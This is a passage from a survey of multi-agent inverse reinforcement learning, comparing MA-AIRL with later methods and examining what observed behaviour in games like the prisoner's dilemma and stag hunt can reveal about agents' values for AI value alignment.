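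where c is above 1 for combinations of actions that occur more often than independent choices would produce, and below 1 for rarer ones. In the corridor with λ = 1, the corresponding factor would be 0.366/0.25 = 1.46 when both people keep right and 0.134/0.25 = 0.54 when one keeps right and the other left. The method first fits each agent's own policy and then fits c to whatever dependence is left.

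Wang and colleagues tested their copula-based method on particles joined by springs, on a simulated car following another, and on robot football. Its errors in predicting actions were 0.037, 0.158 and 0.221, compared with 0.055, 0.242 and 0.311 for the best of six other methods on each dataset. The six did not include MA-GAIL or MA-AIRL. They also tested the independence assumption more directly by removing the copula and keeping everything else. On robot football, this raised the negative log-likelihood, which measures how badly a model fits new data, from 0.068 to 3.243.

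They also claim that a copula remains valid when one agent is replaced, as when a football team brings on a substitute. To test this, they doubled one agent's actions, refitted the individual policies and kept the old copula. On robot football, the fit was nearly as good as with a new copula (0.114 against 0.077). On the driving data it was much worse (0.447 against −0.953), and the gap was larger than the improvement the copula had made in the original driving test. The claim holds for the football and spring data, but hardly for the driving data.

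The method does not learn a reward, so it advances the project's aims of imitation and interpretability but not the recovery of values. It makes a modest contribution to interpretability through a plot of the copula, which shows that one defender's movements follow those of the other defenders more closely than those of the forwards.

Wang and colleagues list the Future of Life Institute among their funders, an acknowledgement missing from the MA-AIRL paper. They don't specify a grant, but the date and subject both suggest the 2018 award rather than Ermon's earlier one.

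### Later algorithms

Many later methods abandoned the contest between policy and discriminator, which tends to make training unstable. They build on IQ-Learn, a single-agent method that Ermon and several colleagues published in 2021. It learns one function, Q(s, a), which estimates the long-run value of an action. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), and the reward follows by subtraction:

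r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(s'), where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024), in *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, extended this to teams. In one five-against-five battle in the video game StarCraft II, their agents won 63% of games, compared with 41% for MA-GAIL and 87% for the experts. Bui and colleagues say their method also beats MA-AIRL, but of the two they ran only MA-GAIL, because they considered their performance similar.

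In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) ran MA-AIRL as well as their own method, MAMQL, in which each agent's Q-function averages over what the other agents are likely to do. They used three tests. The first was a new game called Gems, in which two agents can each collect gems of their own colour for 1 point or stand on purple gems at the same moment for 6. The second was the cooking game Overcooked, and the third had four cars negotiating a crossroads.

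| Average return | Expert | Behaviour cloning | MA-AIRL | MAMQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gems (per agent) | 14.42 | 4.45 | 2.04 | 13.05 |
| Overcooked | 24.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 13.23 |
| Crossroads | 1.72 | −0.14 | −1.62 | 1.71 |

MA-AIRL almost never delivered a soup in Overcooked, and it did worse than simple cloning in the other two games. Yu and colleagues started the method from cloned policies, so it should not normally end up so far below them, and part of the gap may come from how the researchers set it up for these games. Even so, a method that fails this badly outside the tasks in its original paper is hard to rely on.

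Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept MA-AIRL and tried to make better use of its demonstrations. They added rotated and mirrored copies to the data, because a group of robots behaving sensibly is still an example of sensible behaviour when the scene is rotated or mirrored. They ran the learned policies on physical robots. The total distance travelled fell from 668.6 to 580.8 when five robots had to gather, and from 1,237.7 to 1,023.8 when four chased a fifth.

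Tian and colleagues also examined the rewards in a simulated gathering task. For an agent towards the right of the group, ordinary MA-AIRL gave higher rewards for accelerating further right, away from most of the others, while the version with symmetry gave higher rewards for moving left. This comparison covers only one randomly chosen moment, but a correlation over whole trajectories can miss this kind of error.

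In the newest comparison, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their method, MA-UITD, against MA-AIRL and MAMQL. MA-UITD learns entirely from recordings, without a simulator. It treats an agent's reward as a weighted sum of features of the state the agent reaches, and learns how much of each feature an action will bring in the long run, averaged over the other agents' likely behaviour.

| | Expert | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
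|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, return | −21.59 | −22.14 | −28.10 | −21.85 |
| Gems, return | 3.58 | 0.52 | 2.59 | 2.95 |
| Navigation, Pearson | – | 0.641 | −0.140 | 0.940 |
| Gems, Pearson | – | 0.230 | 0.142 | 0.711 |

MA-AIRL still works on the kind of task it was designed for. In navigation with two agents, it easily beat the method that had outperformed it everywhere a year earlier. In this version of Gems, half of the demonstrations showed pairs cooperating on the purple gem and half showed them competing. MA-AIRL's agents never collected a purple gem, so they learned only one of the two patterns. Purple gems made up 51% of the gems collected by MAMQL's agents and 45% of those collected by MA-UITD's agents.

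Zhang and colleagues measured the reward for each step in games held back from training, so their correlations are not comparable with those from 2019. This is a stricter test, since shaping changes the rewards of individual steps even when it preserves the order of the totals. MAMQL's results in Gems again show that a method can reproduce much of the experts' performance without recovering the true reward. It earned 72% of their return with a reward that barely correlated with the true one. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports the same problem for maximum entropy and inverse Q-learning methods in general, which can reproduce expert behaviour while incorrectly inferring what the agents want for themselves and how much they care about others.

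Zhang and colleagues also applied MA-UITD to the behavior of pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. The inferred rewards suggest that followers valued being close to their partner more than leaders did (p = 0.026, from five pairs). As with the drivers and pilots, no true reward was available for comparison. The researchers also let the reward depend only on the two animals' positions and the distance between them, so the method would have attributed any other motive, such as fear of open space, to position or distance.

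## 2021 to 2026: what behaviour reveals about the agents' values

A designer who wants an AI system to respect people's values might infer a reward for each person from their interactions and treat those rewards as the values. The rewards would then have to rank outcomes as the people themselves would, not just reproduce their behaviour. The LSBRE formula shows that even complete knowledge of behaviour may not determine that ranking.

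### A prisoner's dilemma with two readings

In a one-shot game, the formula makes the probability of each of agent i's actions proportional to exp(λr_i), given the other agents' actions. Adding to r_i any amount that depends only on the others' actions multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor. The factor cancels, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. With λ = 1, each defects with probability e²/(1 + e²) = 0.881 if the other cooperates, and e/(1 + e) = 0.731 if the other defects. In the LSBRE, both defect 56% of the time and both cooperate only 3% of the time. Now subtract 3 from each agent's reward whenever the other cooperates:

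| Agent's action | Other's action | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

Defecting still gains 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the probabilities stay the same. But mutual defection now gives each agent 1, while mutual cooperation gives each 0. A system that used the original rewards to help these two agents would try to get them to cooperate, and one that used the new rewards would try to stop them from cooperating.

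An and Du (2026) prove the general version in *DIML*. If λ is known, an agent's choice probabilities determine the differences in reward between its own options for each combination of the others' actions. They don't determine a term that is added equally to the rewards of all those options and can vary with the combination. So the choices show what an agent prefers to do, but not what it would like the others to do. This gap is serious because much of what people value when they are with others is how those others act.

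The derivation holds only for one-shot games. Suppose the game repeats with a discount factor of 0.9, and the partner starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move. Under the original rewards, always cooperating is worth 30 and always defecting 14. Under the new rewards, they are worth 0 and 11. A far-sighted agent would cooperate under the original rewards and defect under the new ones. An observer could therefore tell the two sets of rewards apart, because the agent's actions now influence its partner's and so reveal what it wants its partner to do.

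### What an equilibrium reveals

Ermon returned to the question of identifiability in 2021 in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper with Kuno Kim, Shivam Garg and Kirankumar Shiragur. They proved necessary and sufficient conditions for behaviour to identify the reward of a single agent that follows the maximum entropy model in a deterministic environment, and gave an efficient algorithm for checking those conditions. A researcher can therefore find out before collecting data whether the data could identify the reward. The result doesn't extend to games, where each agent's behaviour also depends on the others.

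Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study games. They describe the feasible set, which contains every combination of rewards that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium, rather than picking one reward for each agent. This set is very large if the observer sees only one Nash equilibrium.

Their example is a stag hunt. In one version, two hunters each get 3 if both go for the stag, 1 if both go for a hare, and 0 if they choose differently. An observer who sees both go for the stag learns only that neither would gain by switching alone. Payoffs of 2 for both choosing the stag, 0 for choosing differently and −1 for both choosing the hare would explain this equally well. But with those payoffs the stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so the hunters no longer need to trust each other as they did in the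 first version.

Mistakes help the observer, because a hunter who sometimes chooses the hare reveals how much worse it is. Freihaut and Ramponi let the hunters choose noisily. One has λ = 0.5 and goes for the stag 78% of the time, and the other has λ = 1 and does so 89% of the time. If the observer knows both values of λ and knows that the hunters have the same payoffs, these percentages give two equations. Solving them shows that the stag is worth about 3 more than the hare when the other hunter goes for the stag, and about 1 less when the other goes for the hare. This rules out the misleading game above, but the observer still can't tell whether the hunters would rather both catch a stag or both catch a hare, which is the same gap as in the prisoner's dilemma.

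Freihaut and Ramponi say that entropy regularisation, which rewards agents for acting somewhat randomly, also guarantees a single equilibrium. This is true of zero-sum games but not of games in general. The corridor game, for example, has three quantal response equilibria once λ exceeds 2.

Agents who act simultaneously reveal even less than the LSBRE formula suggests, because their behaviour depends only on rewards averaged over what the others are likely to do. In the prisoner's dilemma with λ = 1, independent players each defect 77.3% of the time. An observer can learn from this that defecting is worth 1.227 more than cooperating on average, but not that the advantage is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. An advantage of 1.227 in both cases would produce the same behaviour. More information is missing when there are more actions. If two agents have ten actions each, one agent's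 policy in a given state provides nine independent numbers, while its reward function has 100 entries for that state.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Stronger assumptions about the rewards can make them identifiable from behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the reward is identifiable up to a constant in zero-sum games where it is the sum of two parts, each depending on one player's action. Because the players' interests are exactly opposed, an observer can infer from each player's choices what the other would like that player to do.

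*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also studies zero-sum games, but assumes that the payoff is a weighted sum of known features. If the players have m and n actions, their choice probabilities give m + n − 2 linear equations for the weights. The weights are unique exactly when the number of independent equations equals the number of weights; otherwise, the method returns a set of possible weights. With ten actions each, the 18 equations can determine at most 18 weights, which is far fewer than the 100 payoffs but may be enough if the features are well chosen.

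Liao and colleagues assume that λ is known. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* instead estimates the weights multiplied by λ, then separates the two using the known overall size of the weights. In simulations with 10,000 observations, its error in the weights was 0.124, about the same as the 0.140 of a method given the true λ. Assuming twice the true λ gave an error of 0.503, and assuming half of it gave 1.045. These errors are almost entirely due to scale, since the true weights have length 1, and halving or doubling them would produce an error of 0.5 or 1. A wrong λ therefore leaves the relative importance of the features intact.

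The amount of data needed is a separate difficulty. Freihaut and Ramponi's upper bound for noisy players grows with the product of the agents' numbers of actions, which they note makes it exponential in the number of players. It also grows with the fourth power of the inverse of the smallest action probability, so it is 16 times as high if the rarest action has a probability of 1% rather than 2%. A better method might need less data, but the bound does explain why careful experts, who seldom show what they think of the alternatives, are hard to learn from.

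### Watching agents in different company

Another way to narrow the choice is to observe the same agents with different partners. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* gives each agent a reward of its own plus a concern for the others:

R_i = r_i + α_i × (average of the other agents' own rewards)

The altruism level α_i is 0 for a selfish agent, positive for a kind one and negative for a spiteful one. Each agent's own reward r_i depends on the state and its own action. In a one-shot game, an agent's action therefore can't affect the others' rewards, so its behaviour doesn't reveal its altruism level. Altruism shows only when an agent's actions change the state and, through it, the rewards the others can get.

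Even when the altruism levels are known, behaviour in one group identifies the agents' own rewards only up to shaping. But if each agent appears in two groups whose other members affect the environment in sufficiently different ways, behaviour determines the altruism levels exactly and the agents' own rewards up to a constant. Intuitively, a false account of an agent's motives might fit its behaviour with one set of partners but not with another. Three groups can be enough for every agent to appear in two.

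The proof assumes that agents know one another's rewards, are equally altruistic towards everyone, and follow a quantal response equilibrium with a known λ. The first two assumptions are doubtful for people, who often misjudge what others want and treat friends better than strangers.

The researchers tested two Bayesian methods on random three-player games with 512 states. Both methods estimate how plausible each possible reward is. The direct method assumes the agents follow a quantal response equilibrium. The policy-first method first estimates the agents' policies, then looks for rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. An altruism error of 1 corresponds to random guessing.

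| Method | Error, several groups | Error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first Bayesian | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct Bayesian | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

All methods had the same total number of demonstrations. Variety helped the policy-first method greatly but made less difference to the direct method, whose model of behaviour was exactly the one that had generated the data. MA-AIRL did worse than guessing, but the researchers had adapted it to a model it wasn't designed for and gave it data from only one group.

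They then tested whether an AI partner could use the inferred rewards to help a colleague. In a simulated kitchen, three slightly spiteful chefs worked in pairs, and the AI partner replaced one of them. The designers could set its altruism to any level, and it used the inferred rewards to decide what would help its colleague. With rewards from the policy-first method and several groups, the colleague did about as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. With rewards from MAMQL, raising the altruism did not help the colleague and sometimes did harm. An AI system that aims to help someone can therefore work against them if it is wrong about what they want.

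### Choosing what to observe

An observer who takes part in the game can also vary its own behaviour to see how others respond. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds noisily. The leader needs to estimate the follower's reward only well enough to choose its own policy, so they measure the estimate's error by how much the leader loses by relying on it.

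Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of data from a single leader policy can make this loss reliably small. For example, a leader who always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma learns how much the follower gains by defecting against a cooperator, but not how the follower would respond to defection. Their algorithm therefore keeps choosing the leader policy whose response should be most informative given the data so far. Its loss falls in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, so quadrupling the interactions halves the loss. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can beat that rate in the hardest games.

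The guarantee assumes a one-shot game played repeatedly, a known λ and rewards made up of known features. It also requires a preliminary phase whose length grows exponentially with λ and the size of the rewards. In a simulation of rangers and poachers, the algorithm roughly matched or outperformed all the alternatives, including some that learned from a known equilibrium.

These results are encouraging for prediction, but they don't resolve the ambiguity in the prisoner's dilemma. Both versions of the rewards predict the same response to every leader policy, so a leader pursuing its own goals would do equally well with either. The difference matters only to a leader that wants to do what is good for the follower.

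### The case for using inferred rewards

This research may matter for value alignment because people show some of their values only when dealing with others. A person driving on an empty road, for example, doesn't show how much delay they would accept to let someone merge. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, add that machines will often act for one person while affecting others, and will need to understand other people's goals to cooperate with them. A self-driving car should recognise, for instance, that another driver is urgently trying to cross several lanes.

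For this kind of coexistence, a reward that predicts behaviour may be enough, even if it isn't the true one. The car needs to know what the other driver will do if it slows down. Zhang and colleagues explicitly aim only for rewards compatible with behaviour, not the unique true ones. They also warn that demonstrations provide little information about states the experts never visited, where the estimate depends largely on the choice of model.

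Predicting how agents will behave can also help someone manipulate them. Dafoe and colleagues note that some of the skills needed for cooperation are closely related to those needed for coercion. In the prisoner's dilemma, a manipulator can predict how each agent will respond using only the differences that behaviour reveals, while someone trying to help the agents also needs to know the part of their values that behaviour doesn't reveal.

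### Objections

MA-AIRL returns one reward per agent and no rule for combining them. Adding the rewards requires a common unit, which can't be inferred from behaviour. Suppose Ana chooses an early train over a late one 88% of the time, and Ben chooses the late one 73% of the time. If both are equally careful, with λ = 1, Ana's preference has a strength of 2 and Ben's a strength of 1, so the sum favours the early train. But if Ben is careless, with λ = 0.25, his preference has a strength of 4 and the sum favours the late train.

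Some rules avoid the problem of units. In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement. Doubling someone's rewards doesn't change which outcome Nash's rule selects. But the rule doesn't help with the prisoner's dilemma. If the fallback is mutual defection, cooperation gains each agent 2 under the original rewards but leaves each of them 1 worse off under the new ones.

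Defenders of the approach can reply that any rule needs the separate rewards as its input, and that choosing the rule openly is better than hiding the choice in a single learned reward. Ermon went further in his proposal, hoping to learn the balance from people's behaviour. The altruism levels are a step towards this, since they measure how much weight people give one another. But how people treat each other is a poor guide to how a machine should treat them if, like the chefs, they are spiteful.

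A second worry is that a wrong model of human error distorts the inferred reward. Estimating λ from the data, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* does, partly addresses this, as does the policy-first method, which assumes only that people are close to optimal. Both treat mistakes as having no consistent direction, but real mistakes often do. A driver who consistently underestimates the speed of oncoming cars will pull out into gaps that are too small, and a method that treats mistakes as noise will infer that the driver prefers near misses. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's reward from their way of making decisions, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Inferring rewards therefore requires some outside knowledge of how people make mistakes, part of which psychology can supply.

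People do not always endorse what they do. They may act from habit, under pressure, or because someone has made the alternative expensive. An and Du criticise multi-agent IRL for confusing preferences with external incentives. A driver who avoids a motorway because of its toll would appear to dislike motorways. By modelling how agents learn from experience, their method estimates the payoffs that a hidden rule, such as a pricing scheme, produces for each joint action. It did this well in simulations, but when given the wrong learning parameters, it badly mispredicted how agents would behave under changed conditions.

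The best reply is to treat inferred rewards as evidence about values, and to separate the parts people would stand by from those they wouldn't. In the kitchen experiment, the researchers did something like this by keeping what each chef wanted for themselves and replacing their spite with kindness. The data made the separation possible, but the researchers decided that spite shouldn't count.

### When the person knows the machine is learning

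In all these methods except the leader's experiments, the observer only watches, and even there the follower does not try to teach. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan proposed cooperative IRL as an alternative. A person and a machine act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, but at first only the person knows what it is. The person knows that the machine is learning, so they can choose their actions partly to teach it.

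In one of their examples, a person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a machine can then make 90 of either or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, but a machine that inferred from this that staples matter more would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and shows that the two are nearly equal in value. The machine then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

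Teaching can also reveal preferences that a person's ordinary behaviour in a one-shot game would not show. The machine's later actions depend on what the person does now, so the person has a reason to show what they want it to do. But the method depends on both sides understanding the arrangement. If the person makes the two staples they would have made anyway, and the machine treats this as a deliberate lesson, it will overestimate how much they care about staples.

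The difficulty is greater with several people, because anyone whose interests conflict with the others' has a reason to exaggerate. Ben could take the late train every time to make his preference look stronger than Ana's. Cooperative IRL avoids this by modelling only one person, who shares a reward with the machine. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows the machine and the person to have different rewards, as when a car and a pedestrian meet at a crossing on their way to different places. The car alternates between inferring the pedestrian's reward from their encounters and improving its own policy in response. Mao and colleagues prove that this process converges, but the car always aims to maximise its own reward, so the pedestrian's interests count only as far as the car's designers included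 them in that reward.
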